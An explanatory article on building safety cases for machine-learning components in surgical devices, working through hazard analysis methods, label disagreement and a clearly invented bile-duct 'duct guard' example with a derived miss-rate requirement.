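# Safety cases for machine-learning components in surgery

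## Learned components in surgery and why they have no full specification

Surgical equipment has contained software for decades. For most of that time engineers wrote all of it line by line, but some of it is now produced by training. For example, engineers may collect thousands of video frames on which surgeons have outlined an organ, and an algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its output resembles the surgeons' outlines. A component whose behaviour comes from data in this way is called a learned component.

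Before a hospital uses a learned component on patients, somebody has to argue that it is safe enough. One established form for that argument is the safety case. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) describes it as a document in which developers give a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate as intended in a defined environment. A safety case is valuable partly because it puts unstated assumptions in writing, where reviewers can challenge them. It suits equipment whose makers can state in advance what each part must do. Nobody can do this completely for a learned component, but methods such as AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, exist to build a safety case without a complete specification.

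### What learned components do in the operating room

The learned components that have reached operating rooms mostly inform the surgeon. Some help to locate instruments, as the TruDi navigation system does in sinus surgery. On Medtronic's Hugo robot, the Instrument Exit Point application displays a notice on the screen when certain instruments leave the camera's view. Medtronic (2026) announced in July that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it. A few products move equipment. ScoPilot steers the laparoscope, the rod-mounted camera that surgeons put into the abdomen, to keep the view steady, according to Surgical Robotics Technology's *Moon Surgical Receives FDA Clearance for ScoPilot™ on Maestro*.

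Other components mark anatomy. Smith+Nephew's TESSA builds a three-dimensional model of a patient's joint from MRI or CT scans and lays it over live video from inside the joint. Its first authorised use is to help surgeons place a bone tunnel when they rebuild a knee ligament (Becker's Spine, *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform*, July 2026). There is also a large research literature on marking anatomy in gallbladder surgery. Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026), for example, trained a network on 73 videos to highlight an "alert zone" where dissection endangers the bile duct (*An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*). Little of this work has reached the operating room. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026)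 examined 39 reports in detail. Of these, 24 went no further than offline tests or internal validation, six showed that a system could run in a working operating room, one followed a system after deployment, and none showed a reduction in bile duct injuries.

Alerts have somewhat better evidence. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning approaches for patient safety in complex surgery* (Ahmed, Othman and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 60 patients in which a learned early-warning system reduced the depth and duration of low blood pressure about fourfold. It also describes a network that checks, during gallbladder removal, whether the surgeon has exposed the anatomy well enough to start cutting. The network's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on adequate and on inadequate views) was 72%.

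In research robots, learned components choose the movements. SRT-H has clipped and cut ducts on excised pig gallbladders. *EndoRSI* (2026) describes an endoscopic robot with learned control that its developers tested on the bench and on excised tissue. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, found no human trials of control by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score.

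### Levels of autonomy

Surgical roboticists usually describe a machine's autonomy on a six-level scale that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017. In the most recent count of authorised robots by level of autonomy, *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024), Lee, Baker and colleagues screened 37,981 database records and found 49 robots with FDA clearances between 2015 and 2023. The August 2026 review of reinforcement learning still relies on their figures.

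| Level | Name | Division of work | Robots in the count by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The surgeon does everything | Outside their scale |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The surgeon controls the robot continuously | 42 |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The robot carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | 4 |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot draws up a plan for this patient, and carries it out once the surgeon has approved it | 3 |
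| 4 | High autonomy | The robot decides and acts while a surgeon supervises | 0 |
| 5 | Full autonomy | No surgeon takes part | 0 |

The boundaries between levels are less clear than they appear in the table. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One, which mills bone to a plan while the surgeon watches, at Level 3, but *Surgery 4.0*, a paper from August 2026, treats robotic bone milling as a Level 4 action, along with laser eye surgery.

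For a safety case, a bigger limitation is that the level is no guide to whether anything in the machine is learned. TSolution One is near the top of the scale, and Lee and colleagues found no claim of machine learning for it, either in its FDA documents or in its marketing. Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features on record with the FDA. One of them, Cirq, is not among the seven robots above Level 1. (Three more had such features in their advertising but not in their FDA summaries, a discrepancy that Lee and colleagues leave unexplained.)

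### The duct guard

The duct guard is an invented example, and its figures don't come from a real device. It is used in laparoscopic cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder through small incisions with a camera inside the abdomen. The gallbladder drains through a short side branch, the cystic duct, into the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the bowel. The surgeon has to cut the cystic duct without damaging the main duct. Cosma and colleagues report estimates that major injuries to the main duct occur in roughly 0.15–0.36% of operations. These injuries can lead to sepsis, repeated surgery and death.

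The system has five parts:

- The camera delivers a stream of video frames.
- The network, the only learned component, takes each frame and marks the pixels that show the bile duct.
- The controller is a short conventional program. It finds the tip of the cautery from a printed pattern on the instrument's shaft, whose known size gives the scale, and works out the distance from the tip to the nearest marked pixel. If that distance is below a fixed margin, it cuts the power.
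- The cautery cuts and seals tissue with electric heat, and can burn only while it has power.
- The surgeon moves the cautery, watches the same video and decides where to dissect.

The guard can only cut power to the cautery. It would count as Level 1, because the surgeon controls the instrument throughout. An error by the network still matters more here than in a system like the one Sonoda and colleagues built, which only highlights tissue on a screen. A surgeon can disregard a bad highlight, but a bad mark in the duct guard determines whether the cautery is live.

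### What the controller has and the network lacks

A specification states what a component must do for every input it may receive, completely enough that engineers can check the component against it. Verification checks whether they built the component to its specification, and validation checks whether they specified the right thing. A controller that cuts power at exactly the specified margin passes verification, but it fails validation if heat from the tip spreads farther through tissue than the margin allows. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to injury, such as a powered cautery touching the bile duct. Risk combines the probability of the injury with its severity.

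The controller's main requirement is to cut the power if the distance is below the margin. An engineer can trace this requirement to the line of code that implements it, and trace any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. To test the controller, the engineer tries a distance just above the margin, one just below it, one exactly on it and a missing value. Every other distance runs through the same branch of the program as one of these, so these tests and a reading of the code cover them all. Habli and colleagues note that developers of critical medical software, such as that in infusion pumps and pacemakers, have traditionally defined its functions this tightly to keep its behaviour predictable.

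None of this applies to the network. Its requirement, "mark the bile duct", corresponds to all of the network's weights at once rather than to any line of code. There are often millions of weights, and no engineer chose any of them individually. This difficulty is separate from opacity, though people often attribute it to opacity. An engineer who could read and understand every weight would know exactly what the network does but would still have no independent statement of what it should do.

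A full specification for a network that identifies the bile duct would have to be a rule over pixels, since pixels are all the network receives. Anatomists define the bile duct by its connections, as the tube that drains the liver into the bowel, but most of that route is outside the camera's view. The camera shows a patch of yellowish tissue, often under fat, and the same colour values can be duct in one frame and fat in the next. Cosma and colleagues list other things that distort the familiar cues: inflammation, scarring, a shrunken gallbladder, a stuck stone, unusual anatomy, bleeding, smoke, pulling too hard on the tissue, and a poor camera angle. The cues mislead even surgeons, who know the anatomical definition. In an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries cited in the same review, a visual illusion was the primary cause in 97%, and typically the surgeon had mistaken the main duct for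 the side branch.

Habli and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a system that recommends drug doses for sepsis. Developers and clinicians only partly understand what they want such a system to do, so they cannot write a full specification for it.

### Labels are a sample

Developers have labelled examples instead of a rule. In *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026) used a dataset that is good by the field's standards: 2,627 images from 289 operations at 136 institutions in 37 countries, with at most ten images per operation, each marked with safe and dangerous zones for dissection. Their networks take images of 128 by 288 pixels. With three colour values per pixel and 256 settings for each value, the number of possible images has about 266,000 digits. That number would not matter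 much if a rule covered all the images, as the controller's one-line rule covers far more distances than anyone could test. But the labels come with no rule that extends them to the next image, so training supplies one, and many different rules fit the same labels.

Protserov and colleagues found that their network was wrongly relying on the position of surgical instruments to identify safe tissue. Instruments were in view in 2,473 of the 2,627 images, and competent surgeons keep the tips of dissecting instruments mostly in the safe zone, so a network can match the labels rather well by treating whatever lies near a tip as safe. To find out how far theirs did this, the researchers compared the zones it drew on pairs of video frames in which an instrument had moved but the tissue behind it had hardly changed. The zones shifted with the instrument. Light had a similar effect, because surgeons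 also point the light where they are working. When the researchers simulated extra light, about 5% of the pixels that the network had marked as dangerous could change to safe. Pasting pictures of instruments into random places during training made the zones more stable, by 4 percentage points on average, and adding random bright spots reduced the 5% to 1.5%. An ordinary test set would not have revealed either effect, because it comes from the same kind of video and has the same correlations.

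This result is a problem for components like the duct guard. The guard is meant for one situation, a live cautery right beside the bile duct, and videos of competent surgery seldom show it.

### Surgeons disagree about the labels

Because experts differ, neither the labels nor the requirement to do what an expert would do can fully specify the network's behavior. There are good measurements of how much experts differ on gallbladder anatomy.

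Surgeons have a written standard for when it is safe to cut during gallbladder removal, called the critical view of safety. It has three criteria: the surgeon has cleared fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the gallbladder, liver and bile duct; the lower third of the gallbladder is free of the liver; and exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. This is about as close as surgery has come to specifying correct exposure, yet the surgeons who labelled the *Cholec80-CVS* dataset still needed additional rules to label it consistently. In *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety*, 19 surgeons and 31 residents scored 283 videos. Agreement between the two groups was 0.632 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.508 for clearing the triangle. Differences in experience may explain some of the disagreement.

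Unskilled labellers cannot explain much of the disagreement in the largest dataset, which the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) organised. *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that 67 candidates went forward to an exam that required at least 75% agreement with expert ratings. Of these, 27 passed, and 20 went on to label 1,000 video clips, with three labelling each clip. On a scale from 0 to 1, these 20 rated their confidence at an average of 0.64 for the training clips and 0.58 for the test clips. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) reports that, of the 495 training videos in which the majority found the critical view insufficient, one of the three experts found it sufficient in 135 (27%).

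When experts disagree about a view, majority voting turns the split into a single label, and the accuracy figures no longer show the disagreement. Xiang and colleagues set a network's threshold in the standard way, so that it would wrongly confirm about 10% of insufficient views on average. On the test videos, it wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed ones, or 21%. The better a network predicts expert opinion, the higher it scores a video that a third of experts would pass, so its errors are concentrated among these videos. More accurate networks did tend to do worse on disputed cases, though Xiang and colleagues call that association uncertain. A stricter threshold reduced the 8 wrong confirmations to 2, but it also cut timely confirmation of good views from 35% to 10%.

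Surgeons do not fully agree with one another, or even with their own earlier labels. In the *Heidelberg Colorectal Data Set for Surgical Data Science* (2020), surgeons labelled the phases of bowel operations. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.68 and 0.79 when four other surgeons' labels were compared with the original ones, and 0.83 when the original surgeon labelled the same material again. Some developers remove videos on which surgeons disagree. *Artificial intelligence for phase recognition in complex laparoscopic cholecystectomy* dropped 77 videos from its main dataset because two surgeons agreed on less than 80% of the frames, and kept 371. This makes the labels more consistent, but it probably also removes many of the operations that are hardest to interpret, which a device in use would still encounter.

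The disagreement comes from the question, not from raters being generally unreliable. Evaluators who watched videos of the *EndoRSI* robot and judged whether each trial had succeeded agreed with the live result on all 546 trials. People can settle whether a robot completed its task, but deciding whether tissue is clear enough to cut takes judgement, and deciding where the bile duct ends and the surrounding fat begins probably does too.

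### No specification, a partial one, or a comparison

A claim about a learned component can have three kinds of support, and a safety case has to state which kind it uses.

When a component has no specification at all, its intended behaviour is defined only by examples, and the evidence for it is its performance on more examples. This is usually the case for components that mark anatomy. In the 2025 *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures*, which covers 25 studies of gallbladder surgery, the average overlap between a network's outline and the reference outline ranged from 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. This measure is useful for comparing networks, but it doesn't show whether the mismatch was on the far side of the duct, where it is harmless, or on the side where the cautery was working.

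A partial specification covers some properties of the behaviour for every input and leaves the rest open. For the duct guard, one such property is that it must cut power within 50 ms after the camera delivers a frame in which the tip is closer to the marked duct than the margin. Engineers can check this by ordinary methods, for the network and controller together, because it refers only to the marked duct and not the real one. For the same reason it is far from sufficient, since a network that marked a patch of liver in every frame could satisfy it. The work by Protserov and colleagues suggests another candidate, closer to the anatomy, which is that the mark must stay where it is if an instrument moves and the tissue does not. Each such property rules out one kind of error, but no list of them is equivalent to requiring the network to mark the bile duct.

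The remaining option is to specify by comparison, requiring the component to be no worse than a surgeon. This is appealing because surgeons already do the task and patients already accept the risk, but the standard depends on which surgeons are chosen. According to Alapatt and colleagues, studies have shown that the critical view is achievable in 90–95% of gallbladder removals, while the rate in everyday practice is often between 10 and 15%. A device could be far better than ordinary practice but far worse than good practice, and its maker could truthfully advertise the first comparison. For anatomy on video, the reference answers used for scoring are also surgeons' opinions.

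A testable comparison between the duct guard and surgeons would have to specify details such as the type of operation, the hospitals and the surgeons' experience. The claim would be roughly that the network misses the bile duct no more often than those surgeons do, as judged by a separate panel whose split votes are reported along with its majority decisions. A manufacturer could collect evidence for this, but the claim would be about a rate over many operations, so it would not limit what the network does with any particular frame.

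## How hazard analysis turns possible injuries into testable requirements

The acceptable miss rate for the duct guard depends on what follows a miss. The cautery may be nowhere near the duct at that moment, or the surgeon may see the danger and stop. Hazard analysis traces the paths from a fault or mistake to an injury. Engineers use these paths to set safety requirements, which are testable conditions that each part of the system must meet to keep a hazard's risk acceptable.

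### The sequence in ISO 14971

Manufacturers of medical devices usually organise this work around ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management. Under it, a manufacturer has to:

1. Write a plan, including criteria for an acceptable risk.
2. Describe the intended use and any misuse that it can reasonably foresee. For the duct guard, one misuse would be to rely on it in an operation on the liver.
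3. Identify the hazards, and estimate how probable and how severe the harm from each would be.
4. Compare each estimate with the criteria.
5. Where a risk is too high, choose a control, put it in place and estimate the risk that remains.
6. Judge whether the benefits outweigh all the remaining risks taken together.
7. Review the process before release, then collect information from production and use, and act on it.

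In ISO 14971, a "hazard" is a source of harm, such as the heat of the cautery, and a hot tip against the bile duct is a "hazardous situation". Safety engineers usually call the situation the hazard.

ISO/TS 24971-2, a companion document for devices that use machine learning, was published on 16 June 2026. It does not cover devices that use large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026). ISO put a first final draft to the vote in August 2025 (ISO, 2025) and a second in February 2026. According to the second draft, the guidance creates no new process and adds no requirements to ISO 14971 (ISO, 2026). Most of it is about where manufacturers should look for hazards. The catalogue entry for the British edition, BSI's *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2*, mentions training data, bias, explainability, autonomy, continuous learning and model drift (a change in performance after release).

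The draft advises manufacturers to set a network's required performance at the start of development, because otherwise the test results could influence the requirement. The second draft also adds a sentence distinguishing these performance criteria from the criteria for acceptable risk. For example, a network could reach a required overlap of 0.7 with the surgeons' outlines and still make all its errors on the dangerous side of the duct.

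### Failure modes and effects analysis

Jia (2021), in *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, distinguishes deductive methods of hazard analysis, which trace a hazard back to its causes, from inductive ones, which trace a small problem forward to its effects. Fault-tree analysis is a common deductive method, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is probably the most common inductive one.

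In an FMEA, engineers list the parts of a system and write down the ways in which each part could fail. For each failure they work out the effect on the whole system, rate how serious and how likely it is, and add a control where the rating is too high. A short version for the duct guard might look like this:

| Part | Failure | Effect | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | The picture freezes | The controller measures an old distance | Cut the power if no new frame arrives within a set time |
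| Printed pattern on the instrument | Blood covers it | The controller has no position for the tip | Treat a missing position as too close |
| Controller | The program stops | Nothing cuts the power | A separate timer cuts the power if the program stops responding |
| Power switch | It sticks in the "on" position | The command to cut the power has no effect | Test the switch before each operation |
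| Network | It marks the wrong tissue, or none | The cautery stays live beside the duct | Limit how often this happens |

The first four rows are useful because each describes a definite event that an engineer can provoke on a bench to check the response. The last row does little more than restate the problem. When the network misclassifies the duct as fat, nothing in it has broken, and its weights are the same as in the previous frame, which it may have marked correctly. The error depends on the image, so there is no worn part to inspect and no failure rate to look up in a catalogue.

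FMEA also considers one failure at a time, so it is good at showing whether a single failure can cause a hazard. In the duct guard, a single failure can do so unless the surgeon steps in. FMEA is less effective at finding hazards caused by combinations of failures, such as a slightly misplaced mark together with a slightly worn pattern that makes the controller overestimate the distance.

### Guide words

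Chemical engineers developed the Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP) to examine what flows through a plant. A team applies a fixed set of words to each flow, asking what would happen if there were none of it, if there were too much of it, or if it went the wrong way. A version for software, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), applies the same idea to information. Its words are omission, commission (something happens that nobody intended), early, late and incorrect. The team then writes a requirement for each deviation that it decides could really occur and would do harm.

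In the duct guard, the flow that matters most is the mark that passes from the network to the controller.

- **Omission.** The duct is in view and the network marks nothing, so the cautery stays live.
- **Commission.** The network marks a duct where there is none, and the controller cuts the power for no reason. This looks harmless, but surgeons also use the cautery to seal bleeding vessels, and a cut at that moment prolongs the bleeding. A surgeon who has lost power several times may also switch the guard off. The guard therefore needs a limit on false cuts as well as one on misses, and tightening either makes the other harder to meet.
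- **Late.** The mark is correct, but the tip has moved on. At an invented speed of 20 mm per second, the tip travels 1 mm in the 50 ms that the guard has to react. The margin has to include that millimetre in addition to the distance that heat spreads.
- **Incorrect.** The mark is in the wrong place. If its near edge is 3 mm too far from the tip, the controller overestimates the distance by 3 mm. This leads to a requirement in millimetres on the side facing the cautery.

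"Early" produces nothing here, since the network cannot mark a frame before it arrives.

This produces more useful results than the last row of the FMEA because the team asks what could be wrong with the mark rather than what could break in the network. But the words don't identify causes or frequencies. "Wrong place" covers the error that Protserov and colleagues found, in which the marked zone followed the surgeon's instruments, but it would not have led anyone to suspect the instruments.

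### Unsafe control when nothing has broken

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people want to prevent and treats accidents as a control problem. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) describes its four steps. Analysts first define the losses and hazards. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. Next, they identify unsafe control actions. Finally, they work out scenarios that could lead to each one.

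For the duct guard, the loss is a burned bile duct and the hazard is a live cautery tip close enough to burn it. Two controllers act on the cautery: the surgeon, who moves it and switches it on, and the guard, which can cut its power. Both depend on the same camera.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and the analysts check each of them for "cut the power". The guard may fail to cut the power when the tip is near the duct, cut it while the surgeon is sealing a vessel, or cut it too late. The analysts had already found these three failures using the guide words. They find a new one by considering the fourth way, in which an action stops too soon or lasts too long. Suppose the guard cuts the power correctly, but the mark then disappears for a single frame. The controller no longer detects a duct within the margin, so it restores the power while the tip is still in the same place.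 The resulting requirement is to keep the power off until several frames in a row show the tip at a safe distance.

The same analysis applies to the surgeon, and this is where STPA is most useful. A surgeon may keep dissecting towards the duct because the guard has not reacted. But the guard doesn't react either when it has found the duct at a safe distance or when it has not found the duct at all, and the surgeon can't tell which is the case. This hazard can arise even when every part is working and every message is on time. A display that shows whether the network is marking a duct would remove the ambiguity, and testers could check that surgeons read it correctly.

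STPA has no step for estimating how often any of this happens, so it cannot by itself produce a limit on the network's error rate.

Hagiwara and colleagues studied diagnosis rather than surgery. They analysed how a clinician works with software that classifies images, and found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. In some of these, the clinician accepts a result without checking it, and in others ignores the software altogether. A related weakness of the study is that some of its constraints are hard to test. For example, the researchers require that the clinician not rely too heavily on the system, but they set no threshold for "too heavily".

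Hagiwara and colleagues proposed using the agreement between different methods of explaining a network's output as a measurable signal. They tried this on 40 images of skin lesions. Two methods that highlight influential regions had an average overlap of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers count anything up to 0.4 as low. A warning based on that pair would therefore appear on most images, and clinicians would probably learn to ignore it. Another pair of methods, which rate the influence of visual concepts, agreed better, at 0.70. No clinicians have tested the interface yet.

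### Users and hospitals as sources of risk

An analysis that stops at the device and its user still leaves out the hospital. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for SAGES, divide the risks of surgical AI by where they come from: the AI system, the clinician who uses it, and the institution that deploys it. Their examples are constructed illustrations, but several are close to the duct guard:

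- **The AI system.** A vision system identifies surgical events with 98% accuracy but fails to detect bleeding behind surgical smoke.
- **The clinician.** A surgeon has already decided which structure is which, dismisses a correct warning from the software, and cuts the main bile duct.
- **The institution.** A tool gets worse over time, and the hospital has no audit that would reveal it before a patient comes to harm.

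Hashimoto and colleagues also draw a bile duct injury as the result of five coinciding failures, two by the developer, two by the hospital and one by the surgeon. For the duct guard, the hospital might contribute by buying instruments from another supplier, whose printed pattern is a slightly different size. The controller would then get the scale wrong in every operation, although neither the network nor the surgeon had changed. None of the analyses above would include this failure unless the team had put purchasing in its diagram. The framework is most useful for checking what a team has left out. It has no procedure for deriving a requirement from a risk.

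### Two studies of sepsis software

Few published studies follow a learned component all the way from hazards to measured requirements. Two that do examine software that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Both used reinforcement learning on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and neither involved treating patients.

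In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) first mapped the clinical work. A doctor chooses a dose, sees the software's recommendation, then makes the final decision, which a nurse carries out. Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant applied the SHARD guide words to this process. They identified six hazards in giving vasopressors: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a delay, and a sudden change between consecutive doses. They left out "early" because clinicians are still studying whether earlier treatment is better.

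The team then focused on sudden changes, which can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm. It found 19 possible causes. Six arise while the drug is being given, such as a kinked line or a nurse's miscalculation. Three arise in the doctor's decision, including accepting a bad recommendation through automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Five arise in the design and training of the software, and five in its input data, such as another patient's test results. This example shows that guide-word methods can cover how people interact with AI if the team includes people in the diagram, although Hagiwara and colleagues rate these methods as only moderately explicit about such interactions.

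These causes led to six requirements. The main one, R0, was that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be close to clinicians' practice. The other five, R1 to R5, covered the input features, the reward, the cost function used in training, the training settings and the selection of patients. Jia and colleagues built a first version designed to satisfy R1 to R5, then checked it against R0 on 2,160 test patients. They counted the patients whose dose ever changed by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in one step, roughly a jump between no drug and the highest dose level.

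| Source of the doses | Patients with a sudden change |
|---|---|
| Clinicians, from the records | 60 (3%) |
| First version of the software | 756 (35%) |
| Modified version | 170 (8%) |

For the modified version, the team gave the software the change from the previous dose as an extra input and penalized large jumps during training. This removed more than three quarters of the sudden changes.

With conventional software, engineers can often argue that a system meets its main requirement because each part meets its own. In this study, the first version followed sensible rules for features, rewards and data but still made abrupt recommendations for 35% of patients, a problem that only direct measurement of the hazardous behaviour revealed.

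The 8% result is more debatable. Jia and colleagues concluded that the modified version met R0, although its rate was still nearly three times the clinicians'. R0 used the word "close" without giving a number, so a reader cannot tell whether 8% passes. If the team had set a limit of 5% beforehand, the same result would have failed. The ISO draft warns about this situation.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) followed the principles of AMLAS to study a different program, the AI Clinician. They defined hazards precisely enough for a computer to count them. Each hazard is a decision to give a patient in a given state what is probably too little or too much treatment. The records contained 984,269 decision points.

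| Unsafe decision | Patient's state | Times the state occurred | Times clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Mean blood pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| Highest vasopressor dose | Mean blood pressure above 95 mmHg | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid | Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
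| Highest fluid dose | Normal blood pressure, high pressure in the central veins, and more than 10 litres of fluid already retained | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

The AI Clinician made fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians in three of the four scenarios. In the third row the difference was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a 30-point reward penalty for each unsafe decision, a value they chose by trial and error. Over all four scenarios, the clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions, the original AI Clinician 20,079 (about 6% fewer), and the retrained one 18,929 (12% fewer).

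After retraining, the model still made 88% as many unsafe decisions as the clinicians had. A penalty in training makes a behaviour less likely but does not rule it out. Since all four scenarios are defined by simple rules about recorded quantities, a few lines of conventional code could have blocked all of these recommendations.

The comparison with clinicians also needs care. Doctors left more than half of very low blood pressures untreated, but some probably had reasons that the database doesn't show. Festor and colleagues found that these decisions were more common in patients who were otherwise less ill, and they acknowledge that some patients at the end of life remained in the data. After retraining, their estimate of the value of the AI Clinician's strategy fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. They expected a fall because the new score includes the penalties. The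 estimate comes from old records and depends on the reward they chose, and they did not examine what happened to patients after safe or unsafe decisions. These limits weaken their claim that the software became safer without losing performance.

This approach only partly works for the duct guard. A sepsis program receives the blood pressure as a number, so its developers can write "highest dose at a pressure above 95" and count violations. The duct guard can measure the distance only to the marked duct, so its main requirement has to limit how often the mark differs dangerously from the real duct, as judged by people who review the recordings.

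### From one injury in 10,000 operations to a 2% miss rate

To calculate that limit, engineers start from the injury rate they will accept and work backwards. The figures in this example are invented. The target is at most 1 bile duct injury from the cautery in 10,000 operations. The cautery tip comes close to the duct in 1 operation in 20. When the tip is close and the network misses the duct, the surgeon notices and stops in time in 9 cases out of 10.

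An injury needs all three things to go wrong: the tip approaches the duct, the network misses it, and the surgeon fails to catch the miss. In symbols,

P(injury) = P(approach) × P(miss, given an approach) × P(surgeon fails, given a miss)

0.0001 = 0.05 × P(miss, given an approach) × 0.1

The allowed miss rate is therefore 0.0001 / (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.02, or 2% per approach. In 10,000 operations there are 500 approaches. At that rate, the network misses the duct in 10 of them, and the surgeon catches 9 of those misses, leaving one uncaught.

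Safety engineers call each approach a demand, an occasion when the component must act correctly to prevent harm. The limit applies to demands rather than video frames because a network that misses the duct in 2% of frames could miss it briefly in many approaches, which does little damage, or throughout a few. A testable requirement would be that, in the stated operating conditions, the guard leaves the cautery live within the margin of the real duct in at most 2% of approaches, as judged by a panel of surgeons.

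The last factor in the multiplication is the easiest to get wrong. It is the share of the network's misses that surgeons catch, which can differ from how often they recognise the duct in general. Inflammation, scarring and fat make the duct hard for both the network and surgeons to recognise, so the network's misses probably include a large share of the cases in which surgeons also go wrong. A surgeon who depends on the guard may also be less watchful. But the catch rate could be higher than surgeons' general recognition rate if the network mostly fails on reflections or smears that a surgeon sees through at once. Only experiments in which surgeons face the network's actual misses can settle the figure. If surgeons catch 5 in 10 misses instead of 9, the allowed miss rate drops from 2% to 0.4%, and a network that still misses 2% would lead to 5 injuries in 10,000 operations.

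The calculation also assumes that every uncaught miss injures the patient, which is pessimistic. Two other simplifications are optimistic. The calculation gives the whole allowance to the network, leaving nothing for a frozen camera or a stuck switch, and it assumes no more than one approach per operation.

An average can also hide a group of patients at much higher risk. Suppose the network misses the duct in 20% of approaches when the gallbladder is badly inflamed, but never misses it otherwise, and that one approach in ten involves a badly inflamed gallbladder. The network meets the 2% limit exactly. But if the other two factors are the same for everyone, patients with bad inflammation face 1 injury in 1,000 operations, ten times the target. This is a good reason to follow the advice of Hashimoto and colleagues that hospitals examine the kinds of error an AI system makes as well as the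 rate. A manufacturer could set separate limits for difficult groups, or exclude them from the operating conditions.

### Failures that nobody imagined

Every method described here depends on people thinking of what could go wrong, so it will miss any failure that nobody on the team imagines. Learned components make such failures harder to foresee. Hashimoto and colleagues write that AI systems may make mistakes less regularly and predictably than people do, and they accept that hospitals cannot foresee every risk.

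The sepsis studies suggest that a hazard analysis can miss hazards. Jia and Habli worked on both studies, yet the two lists of hazards differ. The 2021 list includes sudden changes of dose, which turned out to affect 35% of patients. The four scenarios in the 2022 study each cover a single decision, so they cannot be used to detect a sudden change between two decisions. A team with only the 2022 list would have had no reason to test for one. Festor and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 study that a finished system would need more scenarios, such as giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure.

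A structured method can at most guarantee coverage of the diagram it is applied to, and somebody has to decide what goes into that diagram. Hagiwara and colleagues concede that no hazard analysis can be certain to be complete, but they maintain that theirs covers the full space of failures between clinician and software in their workflow. At most, this is true of the diagram they drew, from which they deliberately left out data quality and errors in the algorithm.

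The hazard list can also be revised after the system is released. In her thesis, Jia started with a hazard analysis of how hospitals give beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, after chest surgery. She used patient records to learn which events occurred together in practice, then confirmed some parts of the analysis and updated others. This method corrects wrong assumptions about how people work, but it can use only what hospitals record, and a new hazard may harm some patients before the pattern appears in the records.

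The most convincing reply is that a team has to foresee effects rather than causes. It can require that a network miss the bile duct in at most 2% of approaches without having guessed that the network would follow the surgeon's instruments. The limit covers misses from any cause, provided that the test recordings include the situations in which they happen. It does not protect against a hazard that is missing from the list. If nobody had thought of a surgeon losing power while sealing a bleeding vessel, a network that marked the entire picture as bile duct would still meet the 2% requirement, because it would never miss the duct.

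## How a safety case for a learned component is built

Hazard analysis produced a testable requirement that the duct guard miss at most 2% of approaches. Passing the test would not settle whether hospitals should use the guard, because the requirement may be too loose, the test recordings may be unlike real operations, and the network in the operating room may behave differently from the one that the engineers tested. In a safety case, the manufacturer explains why it believes that none of these problems exists.

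The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). Under this approach, a regulator sets goals, and the companies that build and run a system must show how they meet them. This suits fast-changing technologies because detailed rules for them soon go out of date.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

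A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the controller cuts the power within 50 ms". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report or a proof. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe it as a rule that bridges the two. Suppose the network missed the duct in fewer than 2% of approaches in recordings of past operations. To conclude that it will miss the duct in at most 2% of approaches in future operations, somebody has to argue that the recordings are typical of those operations and that there are enough of them.

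Every claim also has a context that defines what it means, such as which operations and hospitals it covers and what counts as a miss. An assumption is something the argument relies on but does not support. If an assumption is false, the claim may be false too, however good the evidence is.

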